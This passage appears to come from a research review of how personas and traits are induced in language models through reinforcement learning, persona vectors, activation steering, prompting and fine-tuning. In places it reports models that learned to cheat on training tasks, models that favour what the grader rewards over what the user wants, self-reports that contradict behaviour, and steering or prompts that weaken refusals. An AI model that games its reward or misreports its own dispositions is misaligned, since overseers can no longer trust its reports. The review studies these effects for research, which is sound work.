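*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) shows that adapters can produce the average effect. Samyani and Jozdien trained a rank-32 adapter on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps. The model improved on beneficial traits in fields outside the training data and on alignment tests, and became more robust to prompts that assign a harmful persona. The results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to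 improve.

### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Reinforcement learning gives the model no examples to imitate, so we may need a different explanation of why traits spread. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) propose one framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it against several training set-ups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (the tasks a model trains on).

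An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, illustrates the reasoning. A model can earn reward in each environment through a habit specific to that environment, or through a general strategy such as working out what the grader rewards. The general strategy can win because it earns more from the start, because the model gets better at it faster, or because practice in one environment helps in the others.

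The last of these can be isolated in a simplified calculation. Suppose that one unit of training strengthens a strategy by 1 in the environment where it takes place and by a fraction τ in every other. If a fixed amount of training T is split equally among N environments, the strategy's strength in each one is

S = (T/N) × [1 + (N − 1)τ].

With one environment, every strategy reaches T. With twenty, each environment gets less training, so a general strategy with τ = 0.5 reaches 0.53T and local habits with τ = 0.05 reach 0.10T. The general strategy is then more than five times as strong as the local habits, and this ratio approaches 0.5/0.05 = 10 as the number of environments, N, grows.

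In the fuller toy model, a rarer strategy needs more variety before it takes over, but enough variety can make up for even a very low starting probability. This result assumes the general strategy has an advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as local habits. The toy model also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at one approach does nothing for the other. *Physics of RL* advises against taking the model's details seriously.

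The argument implies that developers who want a coherent trait should train it in many different settings, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did with twelve fields. But it doesn't establish which general strategy the model will learn. A model that learned to seek reward would pursue that aim very consistently but could still have quite inconsistent traits. To get reward, it would describe itself as careful if graders like careful assistants, and take risks in any task where risks score well, so its self-report would contradict its behaviour.

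Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes models favour what their grader rewards. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that their grader rewarded one thing and another authority, such as the user, wanted something else. Models from later in the run sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

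### One axis or many traits

Emergent misalignment, warmth training and beneficial training could all reflect a single dimension from good to bad. We would expect the toxic persona feature, the common representation of general misalignment and the weak shared factor found across alignment tests if training mostly moved a model along this dimension. If so, a developer could make a model better or worse overall, but could not make it both cautious and blunt, or both warm and honest.

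Some findings suggest that fine-tuning can change behaviour along more than one dimension. A model that starts acting as if it were in the nineteenth century has changed without becoming better or worse. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* found that the representations behind self-awareness are specific to each domain, so the direction behind one learned behaviour does not work for all the others. Separate directions allow for separate traits, but they might also mean that each behaviour comes with only its own self-description, not a broader trait.

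Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose the reward for each of its own answers. The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed human feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others produced hyphenated nonsense. Zhong found them "largely self-consistent" across questions, but calls the work a toy project. The questions were mostly about the model itself, and many of the trained models said yes to whatever they were asked, which would make their answers agree even without a coherent character.

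Traits may also be the wrong unit for describing models. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing them by the computations that influence their actions, many of which are active only in certain contexts. Examples would be a response to a hidden trigger or a habit of deferring to sad users. Researchers who expect such patterns would vary the subject, format and type of user in their tests, and record where a behaviour stops as well as how often it occurs.

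## Activation steering experiments

The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is a single internal direction associated with a family of bad behaviours. Other researchers deliberately look for one such direction per trait and add it to a model's activations to see what changes. These experiments treat one base model with one steering setting as an individual, usually with no description of the trait in the conversation.

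### Extracting a persona vector

Most recent studies follow the method in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both ends of each Big Five trait, as follows. A strong language model reads a description of the trait and writes forty questions, a scoring guide and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers keep the other half for testing. They average the residual-stream activations over the tokens of each answer, subtract the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the prompts that bring the trait out, and use the vector from the layer where steering works best.

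A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activations when it plays a prompted character and when it plays the opposite character. Prompted characters change how a model talks more reliably than what it chooses, so steering with the vector may do the same.

These directions appear early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from 17 stages of the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished assistant. This fits the persona selection model, in which later training selects from characters that a model has already learned. But a model at that stage can barely write coherent text, so its "evil" direction more likely represents a kind of writing than a way of making decisions. The direction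 also changes a good deal afterwards, as the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones.

### Reading a trait and keeping it out of the weights

Besides steering a model towards or away from a trait, a persona vector can serve as a gauge. For activations h, the reading is

p = h · v / ‖v‖,

which rises as the activations move in the trait's direction. To see what fine-tuning has done, a researcher takes the average reading on the same prompts before and after training and computes the difference.

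Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned models on many datasets, some written to produce a trait and others containing errors such as wrong answers to medical or mathematical questions. How far fine-tuning shifted a model's activations along a trait's vector correlated at .76 to .97 with how strongly the model then showed that trait. Shifts along other traits' vectors correlated with it at .34 to .86, so part of the signal is common to several bad traits.

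These correlations are across differently trained versions of one base model, which is the right kind of population for testing coherence. But the trait scores came from a language model that rated written answers, so the correlations relate a model's internal state to ratings of its text. They don't show whether either predicts behaviour in a separate task.

The same team also proposed preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a shift of d along the vector. If the software already supplies a shift of c, the weights only need to learn

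d − c,

and this is all that remains when the software stops adding the vector. At c = d the weights would learn none of the trait.

Preventative steering gives only partial protection. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination (stating invented facts). After training without steering, the models scored 89% to 100% for the trait. With the strongest preventative steering, they still scored 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination.

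The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests than on hallucination. In the larger Qwen model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test fell from 91% to 6%, while hallucination fell only to 70%. Tang and colleagues suspect that training on the hallucination data had weakened the model's refusals and that the steering mostly counteracted this. Each result comes from a single run, but the size of the drop suggests that a vector can strongly affect behaviours other than the one it is named after.

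Preventative steering could also provide a better control adapter. Two adapters trained on the same examples, one with the steering vector applied and one without, would differ mainly in what the vector represents. If they also differed on behavioural tasks, their shared pipeline could not explain the difference.

### The assistant axis and activation capping

Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the assistant as a whole. Their assistant axis is a direction that separates a model's default assistant from the other characters it can play, so a falling reading suggests that another character is taking over. Activation capping limits how far the reading can move. If u is a vector of length one along the axis and τ is the lowest acceptable reading, the software replaces h by

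h + max(0, τ − h · u) u.

Capping raises any activation along the assistant axis that is below a set limit to that limit, and leaves the others unchanged. It therefore acts only when the model drifts, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. Reversing the signs sets an upper limit instead, and any trait's direction can replace the assistant axis.

Capping directly addresses persistence, and in *Persona Cartography* it kept openness low for 15 turns. However, it guarantees only a stable reading. If the reading tracks a model's tone more closely than its choices, the choices can drift while the reading stays within the limit.

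### Traits that respond to steering

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. Among traits that started below 70, they called those that gained at least 10 points steerable and those that hardly moved intractable.

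All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being goal-oriented or collaborative, were natural in both models. Steering raised their scores by only 3.8 points on average in one model and 2.4 in the other. The largest gains were for hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which assistants normally avoid. Feng and colleagues found the same asymmetry within one trait. At the highest steering strength they used, the "dependable" vector barely changed a score of 93.5, while the "careless" vector raised its score from 2.8 to 96.2.

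A developer who wants a more careful agent may therefore gain little from adding a carefulness vector, at least by these measures. The measures are lenient, however. In the agent questions, the model describes how it would proceed in a given situation, and it can easily describe a careful plan without being careful. An improvement would be easier to detect on a behavioural task that the unsteered model often fails.

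Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering did slightly better for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse for types of character such as pirates or doctors (67.1 against 88.7) and for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They conclude that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge an identity requires.

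That explanation is plausible, but the ranking depends on the measure. Across steering strengths, character types reached higher peak scores than personality traits did. A large gap between the trait-high and trait-low examples did not predict success (r = −.05), so researchers have to try a vector to find out whether it works.

### Choices in new situations

Zhang and colleagues went further than rating text. They used a framework from psychology that explains behaviour through a person, a situation and the interaction between them, with an internal feature of an 8-billion-parameter model as the "person".

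For each Big Five trait, the researchers generated 500 pairs of sentences about everyday situations. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, such as a friend needing comfort after a break-up, but one ends with a trait-high reaction and the other with a trait-low one, so much of the wording unrelated to the trait is the same on both sides. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find individual features that were active much more often on one side, rather than averaging the differences into one vector. They steered the model with each candidate feature and chose one per trait that visibly changed its answers in the right direction. The chosen features still distinguished the two sides after another model had reworded all the sentences.

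The next test used new situations in which a user asks for advice. The model had to reason about each situation and pick one of several options, some typical of high scorers on the trait and some of low scorers. The table shows how often the model picked a trait-high option when the researchers pushed it towards the high end of the trait and then towards the low end. The prompts told the model to play a high or a low scorer.

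| Trait | No intervention | Steered, up / down | Prompted, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% / 63% | 76% / 61% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% / 83% | 86% / 82% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% / 40% | 57% / 21% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% / 10% | 22% / 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% / 52% | 62% / 40% |

Steering moved all five traits in the intended direction, although openness hardly moved. Averaged over the five traits, the gap between raising and lowering a trait was 17 percentage points for both steering and prompting. A program extracted the choices, so an emotional tone alone could not raise the score. This makes the result better evidence for a disposition than a rating of style would be. Tone could still influence the choices indirectly, because the options are written advice, and a model that is more likely to produce anxious words may also choose the more anxious-sounding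 option.

### Social tasks

Zhang and colleagues then used the same features on a test of social abilities. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and this selection includes some that fit the traits and some that don't.

| Feature | Ability | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 29 | 52 | 52 |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility | 45 | 57 | 62 |
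| Extraversion | Expressiveness | 41 | 45 | 52 |
| Extraversion | Conversation | 59 | 59 | 54 |
| Extraversion | Ethical competence | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Neuroticism | Pursuing goals | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| Neuroticism | Social warmth | 47 | 50 | 56 |

Some of the benefits and costs match findings about people, such as the effect of conscientiousness on responsibility, but the match is less general than the researchers claim. The extraverted model became worse at conversation and teamwork, and the neurotic one became socially warmer. The researchers suggest that neuroticism makes the model's writing more emotionally expressive. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result, and it could have fit the opposite result too.

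Some of the tests also seem very small. The scores for organisational skill are all multiples of one eleventh, as they would be in a test of 11 questions. One more correct answer on such a test adds about nine points. The study also did not steer with random features of similar strength for comparison. Any sufficiently strong disturbance would raise some scores and lower others, and with dozens of abilities and five traits, some of those changes would resemble human personality by chance. Testing predictions made in advance and comparing the results with those from random features would show how much of the pattern is due to the traits.

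### Agreement with human personality research

A similar difficulty affects the comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This team, which is unrelated to the *Persona Vectors* team, steers by strengthening and suppressing selected neurons instead of adding a vector. They induced the high and low ends of each Big Five trait in several models and ran six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. In 14 of 19 comparisons, scores at the high and low ends differed in the direction psychologists would expect in people.

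The comparisons are not independent, because the same models and steered conditions appear repeatedly. If they were independent coin tosses, 14 or more would agree about 3% of the time. The breakdown by trait is also puzzling. Agreement is 87.5% for both openness and conscientiousness, and 57.1% for neuroticism. The smallest counts that give these rates are 7 out of 8 for each of the first two traits and 4 out of 7 for the third, which already makes 23 comparisons.

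Even if the count is right, one general effect could produce most of the agreement. Nearly all the human predictions are that people at the socially desirable end of a trait (open, conscientious, extraverted or calm) will do better. If steering towards the undesirable end makes a model less likely to engage with a question, it will do worse on almost everything, and four separate traits will appear to behave as they do in people. The low-extraversion setting, for example, cut scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks by an average of 39.5 points.

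The comparison with no steering strengthens this suspicion. All ten settings, including opposite ends of the same trait, raised the average instruction-following score by 11 to 15 points and lowered the average score on the hard reasoning tasks. Reversing a trait should reverse its effects, so this shared effect must come from the intervention itself. Chen and colleagues treat it as a general change in the model's cognitive state. Steering random neurons by the same amount would be a simple way to measure it. The effects on reasoning were also close to noise in their largest model (14 billion parameters).

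The study shows that steering can change performance on tasks unrelated to personality. But accuracy on a reasoning test is a poor measure of whether a model is curious or persistent, and the 14 agreements are weak evidence that the steered models have human-like traits.

### Whether one setting suits every situation

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Personas* that a trait's internal form varies with the topic of conversation, whereas researchers who steer with a fixed vector assume it stays much the same. For each of 30 topics, such as parenting and philosophy, they identified the neurons that distinguish high from low scorers on a trait. In a simplified map of these neuron patterns, the largest distances between topics for one trait were comparable to the distances between different traits. Similar topics lay close together, so the variation was not just noise.

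IRIS compares a new question with the stored topics and steers the neurons linked to the closest matches. On PersonalityBench, where a language model rates answers to open questions from 2 to 10, IRIS averaged 9.59. The fixed version of the same neuron method and a detailed persona prompt both averaged 9.43, while a LoRA adapter averaged 9.61. On a harder test with more varied situations, IRIS scored 9.26 and the fixed version 9.09.

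Wei and colleagues have better evidence that the internal patterns vary than that fixed steering fails. Feng and colleagues report a score of 9.60 on PersonalityBench using persona vectors, which don't change with the topic. Such small differences near the top of a scale can't show whether fixed steering fails.

The variation across topics could matter more outside chat. If conscientiousness involves different neurons in a conversation about dating than in one about music, it may involve different ones again when an agent deletes files. Researchers almost always extract vectors from conversation, so steering could fail on held-out tasks even when it works well on every chat topic. The trait could still be coherent if individuals kept the same rank order across settings, but neither team measured that.

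### The cost in fluency

Stronger steering eventually damages the text. Bas and Novak found that as steering strength increased, trait scores rose and then fell, while fluency declined throughout. Across all their trials, steering averaged 49.3 out of 100 for fluency and 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompting averaged about 88 and 80. When Zhang and colleagues used a standard averaged vector to increase neuroticism, only 14% of the model's answers remained usable. In one answer, the model repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck. The neuroticism score of 93% counts only the usable answers, so it overstates how well the steering worked.

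Benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's writing. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) steered two models towards six personas. For all but the hallucinating persona, scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the model's ordinary writing had become incoherent. Many behavioural tasks also need only a short answer. A model that can't write coherently can still name a number of cards to turn over, so a change in that number may reflect the incoherence instead of the trait. Researchers who use such tasks should also check the model's longer answers at the same steering strength.

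Izawa and colleagues traced much of the problem to adding the vector to the residual stream, which also disturbs much unrelated information. In each model, they found three attention heads (small components within one attention layer) that contributed most to all six personas. Steering only these heads gave a better balance of trait and fluency in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score over settings that kept fluency at 80 or above rose from 17.8 to 60.7.

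### Measured doses

A steering strength of 2 can mean a mild trait in one model and a caricature in another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, let the user request a trait score instead. They trained a small network that reads a trait description and the model's current activations and computes how to change them. They then measured the average trait score ŝ(u) at a range of strengths u. For a requested score r, the software uses the lowest strength that should reach it:

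u* = the smallest u for which ŝ(u) ≥ r.

In tests of evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the method produced stronger traits than the standard averaged vector when average fluency was at least 75.

| Model | Standard vector | Dosing method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.2 | 86.0 |

For Qwen, the whole gain came from the evil trait, which rose from 3.3 to 71.5. The standard vector was slightly better for the other two traits. The new method is also trained, and its effect depends on the input, so it resembles an adapter with adjustable strength more than a fixed vector.

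The doses were fairly accurate on new questions. When the requested sycophancy scores for Qwen were 20, 40, 60 and 80, the actual scores were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. But these averages cover only the requested scores that a model could reach, which were 22 of 28 for Llama and 14 of 28 for Gemma.

Applying a steering vector at several strengths allows a dose-response test. If the vector carries a disposition, behaviour should change steadily as the strength increases and reverse when the vector's sign is reversed. A change that appears only when fluency starts to fall would suggest that steering is damaging the model instead. Comparing steering strengths would still not show that self-reports and behaviour have a common cause.

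Comparing methods at doses that produce the same trait score would be more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives a steered model and a prompted model the same score of 60 for sycophancy in conversation, but under pressure the steered model changes its answer to 30% of moral dilemmas and the prompted one to 10%. The judge's score would then be a poor guide to behaviour, and steering would affect something that the prompt does not. If both models changed 10% of their answers at every matched dose, steering would have no advantage beyond its effect on tone.

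Jin and colleagues did not run such a test, and their scores come from a language model's ratings of short answers. Questionnaires are not much better. *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* (2026) uses a judge to check shifts in individual traits and a Big Five inventory to check the model's overall profile, but a model that talks in an exaggerated way could do well on both.

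### A disposition or a tone

When steering raises a trait score on many kinds of questions, the vector may be giving the model a disposition that affects its decisions, or a tone that language-model judges score highly. Bas and Novak acknowledge that their judge may prefer exaggerated answers to subtle ones.

The findings about the three attention heads support the second reading. The same heads contributed most to evil, sycophancy, humour and passion, which have little in common as dispositions but are all recognisable ways of talking. Izawa and colleagues also switched off these heads and a few similar ones while prompting the model to play each persona. The trait scores fell sharply, while fluency and factual knowledge stayed the same. Switching off random heads did not do this. The researchers call the heads they identified "Style Modulation Heads", although they also found that harmful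 personas partly depend on other circuits.

Other results are hard to explain as changes in tone. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions*, a single steering vector reproduced the full effect of training on a behaviour. Tang and colleagues' vectors changed how often models complied with harmful requests, and steering also changed advice choices in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A vector's effect may depend on the examples used to derive it, with examples of choices affecting choices and examples of in-character speech mainly affecting speech.

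Researchers could test this directly by repeating the attention-head experiment with a behavioural task. They would prompt a model to be cautious, switch off the heads and let it play the card game. If its language became neutral but it still turned over fewer cards than usual, its cautious behaviour would not depend on its tone.

Another test would remove the tone from the vector itself. The researchers would write pairs of answers that make the same choice in a cautious and a neutral tone, and extract a tone direction t from them. They would then steer with what is left of the caution vector v:

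v − [(v · t) / (t · t)] t.

The model should respond to each task with only a number or an action, so that cautious wording can't affect the result. Random vectors of the same length should serve as controls. If the remaining vector still made the model turn over fewer cards and back up files before deleting them, and the opposite vector had the opposite effect, a change in tone would be hard to accept as the explanation.

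## Direct comparisons and what a fair test requires

Even if a steering vector changes a model's choices, a good prompt or an adapter might change them just as much. A few studies have compared these methods directly, but their results differ on which one gives a model the deeper character, partly because they used different targets and measured different things.

### Examples, adapters and vectors on the Big Five

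Handa and colleagues compared adapters, steering and prompts containing worked examples on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3 8B, they compared only adapters and prompts. They trained each adapter for two passes through a set of high-scoring answers, and tuned the steering layer and strength separately for each trait. The table shows how much each method raised an automated 0-to-1 score for the target trait.

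| Trait | Gemma, examples | Gemma, adapter | Gemma, steering | Llama, examples | Llama, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .91 | .78 | .64 | .94 | .90 |
| Agreeableness | .50 | .97 | .44 | .32 | .95 |
| Neuroticism | .97 | .95 | .50 | .99 | 1.00 |
| Openness | .24 | .21 | .10 | .17 | .06 |
| Conscientiousness | .81 | .78 | .29 | .83 | .84 |
| Average | .69 | .74 | .39 | .65 | .75 |

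Handa and colleagues conclude that adapters produce the strongest traits, but the adapters' lead comes entirely from agreeableness. Across the other four traits, prompting with examples averages .73 on both models, while the adapters average .68 on one and .70 on the other. The agreeableness gap is also hard to interpret because each method had its own baseline. If neutral examples already made the model sound fairly agreeable, agreeable examples had less room to raise the score.

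The test also suited the adapters, because the researchers relied mainly on a classifier and prompts from the same earlier project that supplied the adapters' training data. They note that models with adapters like these can start using emojis, and take this as a sign that training reorganises the model around the trait. The emojis could equally be a stylistic habit that a classifier learns to score highly.

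Handa and colleagues also say that adapters reduce a model's abilities more than prompts do, but their figures support this only weakly. On a general knowledge test, Gemma lost 7 points on average with either method. On a set of 53 assistant tasks, it gained 8 points with examples and lost 6 with adapters, but each task is worth nearly 2 points and the researchers ran the test once. Llama's average changes were 2 points or less.

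Steering lowered scores much more, by an average of 26 points on the knowledge test and by 45 with the agreeableness vector. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. To lose 45 points and still match guessing, a model would have to start at 70%, which is unlikely for one with 2 billion parameters. The steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers. On a test of social bias, the agreeableness and neuroticism vectors shifted the score by exactly the same amount, which also looks more like general disruption than the effect of two different traits.

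Prompts have drawbacks that these tests missed. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models with and without a persona prompt. The persona improved the depth of expert content but lowered strict instruction-following accuracy by 17 to 30 points in every model. Many behavioural tasks require an answer in a fixed format, so a persona prompt could change the score by making the model ignore the format.

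### Strong on the questionnaire, weak elsewhere

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, measured personality in three ways. They gave the models a questionnaire, asked them to respond to described situations, and used a classifier trained on human essays to estimate their traits from their writing style. They also set each method to the widest range it could reach without damaging the text, which is fairer than comparing methods at arbitrary strengths.

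For extraversion, models fine-tuned with supervised training or DPO did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the situational questions and writing style. Steering a narrow band of middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the last two measures. Example prompts produced the clearest difference in style but pushed nearly every situational answer to the maximum score. Across all five traits, prompts did best overall.

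Steering did much better here than in Handa and colleagues' study. Selection may explain part of the difference, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried more than 15,000 configurations across their methods and highlighted the most successful. The fine-tuning result matters more for coherence, because a researcher who gave those models only a questionnaire would have overestimated what training had achieved.

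The same study happens to include a matched comparison, using emotions instead of traits. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B expressed the target emotion in open-ended answers and how often it chose that emotion when asked how it felt.

| Method | Open-ended answers | Multiple-choice self-report | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example prompt | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Steering, two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
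| Steering, all layers | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

Models trained or steered with three of the methods expressed the emotion almost equally often, but the rate at which they reported feeling it ranged from 1.7% to 98.6%. The lowest rate, from steering every layer, is below what choosing at random among eight emotions would give, so the steering may have disrupted the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Some of the open-ended answers also described feelings, so the test separates self-report from behaviour less clearly than a comparison of words and actions would.

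Comparing methods can also help explain a side effect. Steering the model towards joy made it easier to jailbreak, and so did prompting it for joy. Since prompting and steering work so differently, the shared effect probably comes from the emotion and not from the method.

### Four ways to be Voldemort

In *Personascope* (June 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues score separately how fully a model takes on a character and how far its behaviour changes. Their characters were Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. They produced Voldemort and Stalin on GPT-4.1 in four ways: examples in the context, a two-sentence system prompt, plain fine-tuning and tag-gated fine-tuning. Tag-gated fine-tuning links the character to special tags, so the model should behave normally when the tags are absent.

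The depth score combines five measures, including whether the model calls itself the character, denies being an AI and stays in role when told to step out of it. The value drift score combines six measures, mostly refusals of harmful requests and answers to questions about values. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge. Both scores run from 0 to 1. These are the results for Voldemort.

| Method | Depth | Value drift |
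|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in context | .48 | .09 |
| Tag-gated fine-tuning, tags present | .59 | .09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | .72 | .41 |
| System prompt | .99 | .64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made from examples refused and the other three gave advice. In a follow-up comment, Berczi describes persona induction from examples as largely role-play, because the models work out that the user wants a character.

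The system prompt matched or beat plain fine-tuning on every identity measure for both Voldemort and Stalin. Fine-tuning led on a few behavioural measures, including a set of questions designed to reveal broad misalignment. The methods ranked in the same order when Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the Voldemort answers.

Whether prompting changed behaviour more than fine-tuning depended on the prompt's wording. The fine-tuned model scored .72 on depth, which measures identity, and .41 on value drift, which measures behaviour. Four versions of the prompt that told the model to stay in character gave drift scores of .56 to .66. A bare "You are Lord Voldemort." gave a drift of only .18, despite a depth of .85. A researcher who tested only the bare prompt would have concluded that fine-tuning changes behaviour more.

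The prompt's effect also depended on the model. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of .96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only .35. Claude seldom refused the identity questions, but kept answering in its usual assistant persona. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character and safety training suppress other personas. If so, Claude's trained character resisted the prompted one, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this by testing the same model without that training.

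Other work also links training to how a model responds to personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers react less to persona prompts than models trained by imitation. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* used Personascope on two Chinese models and found that calling the model Claude changed GLM's style and behaviour but not Kimi's. A prompt baseline measured on one model may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

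Value drift counts only movement towards harm, so it does not measure behavioural coherence. The prompted Marie Curie persona scored high on depth and near zero on drift. A perfectly coherent Curie should score the same way, because Curie, like the default assistant, would not help with harmful requests. To test the persona's coherence, researchers would need to present choices that Curie and the default assistant should make differently.

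Berczi and colleagues also report several limits of their study. They collected eight samples per question for most configurations, and their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs, judgements and prompt phrasings. The phrasing of the test questions also mattered a great deal. One probe of the tag-gated model scored .80 with a leading question and 0 with an open one, and another measure of in-character reasoning fell from .94 to .55. The published scores use the open questions.

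### A name without the values

A model can also adopt a name without the behaviour that should go with it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), gives an example from models that became misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Some of these models spontaneously called themselves Thor, an AI that claimed to expose threats to the AI community.

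Berczi and colleagues took a fine-tuned, misaligned version of the model from that study and added a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model named itself Thor in all eight samples, but its depth score was only 0.51, because it went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant under stricter questions. It refused all 40 harmful requests. On two tests of values it scored 75 and 85 out of 100 for alignment, whereas the deepest version of Voldemort scored 28.

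Both the weights and the prompt had changed, so this gap between self-description and behaviour is not peculiar to prompting. But Thor had learned to cheat on tasks, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison gas might still cheat when given code to write. If Thor does, the headline scores missed the one kind of behaviour that its training had changed.

### Why the findings on prompts conflict

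Maiya and colleagues found nearly the opposite of the Voldemort result. Their prompted personas often collapsed when the model was told to drop them, while character-trained ones stayed recognisable. A commenter on *Personascope* pointed out this conflict and asked whether a 70-billion-parameter model simply follows system prompts better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

Model size probably explains some of it, since Maiya and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion parameters. But Claude's low score shows that capable models don't always adopt a persona. A persona that starts strong may also not last. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven leading models and found that prompted personas faded towards default behaviour in long dialogues.

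The choice of characters may matter more. Training data contains a great deal about Voldemort, so his name alone can elicit a voice, a history and a set of values, but it contains much less about a "nonchalant assistant". In Bas and Novak's comparison, steering matched prompting on personality traits but fell far behind on public figures, which also suggests that prompting has an advantage with famous people. Results for Voldemort and Stalin are therefore close to the best case for prompting, and a poor guide to how well it works for traits such as caution.

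Pressure to leave the role cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies applied it. If the depth score is a simple average, a score of .99 over five measures means none was much below .95, so the model prompted to play Voldemort almost always stayed in role when told to stop. However, its system prompt had told it to answer everything in character, so it was following an earlier instruction when it refused to stop.

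The two studies also measured different things. Personascope would give a low depth score to a sarcastic assistant that admits to being an AI, even if it remains just as sarcastic. Maiya and colleagues' classifier detects a style of writing and does not assess who the model claims to be. Neither score directly tests whether a character's self-description predicts its choices.

Finally, neither study compared equally strong methods. Berczi and colleagues compared a strong prompt with plain fine-tuning, while Maiya and colleagues used preference training and introspection. A strong prompt can outperform a weak fine-tune, but that result would not be evidence about fine-tuning in general.

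The findings are therefore compatible. A direct test would use two characters, Voldemort and a sarcastic assistant, on small and large versions of Llama, and compare Maiya and colleagues' full recipe with a carefully written prompt for each character. If prompting worked better only for Voldemort, the likely reason would be the character's fame. If it worked better for both characters but only on the larger model, the likely reason would be model size.

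### What each model can read during the test

A trained model takes the test with no persona text in its context, so it cannot reread its instructions as a prompted model can. But removing the prompt before the behavioural task would make the prompted model fail automatically, so it would not show whether prompted personas act on their descriptions. A fair comparison keeps the prompt or steering vector in every session, including the separate sessions for self-report and behaviour.

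Adapters, too, can have an unfair advantage if their training data includes the model's descriptions of itself, as in Open Character Training. The training data should therefore show the trait only through choices.

### Matching the strength of the methods

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show why strength has to be matched. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on other subjects. If p is the rate on the training subject and q is the rate on another subject, the results lay close to a line of the form

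Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted the results for all five models and for a wide range of learning rates, training lengths and adapter ranks.

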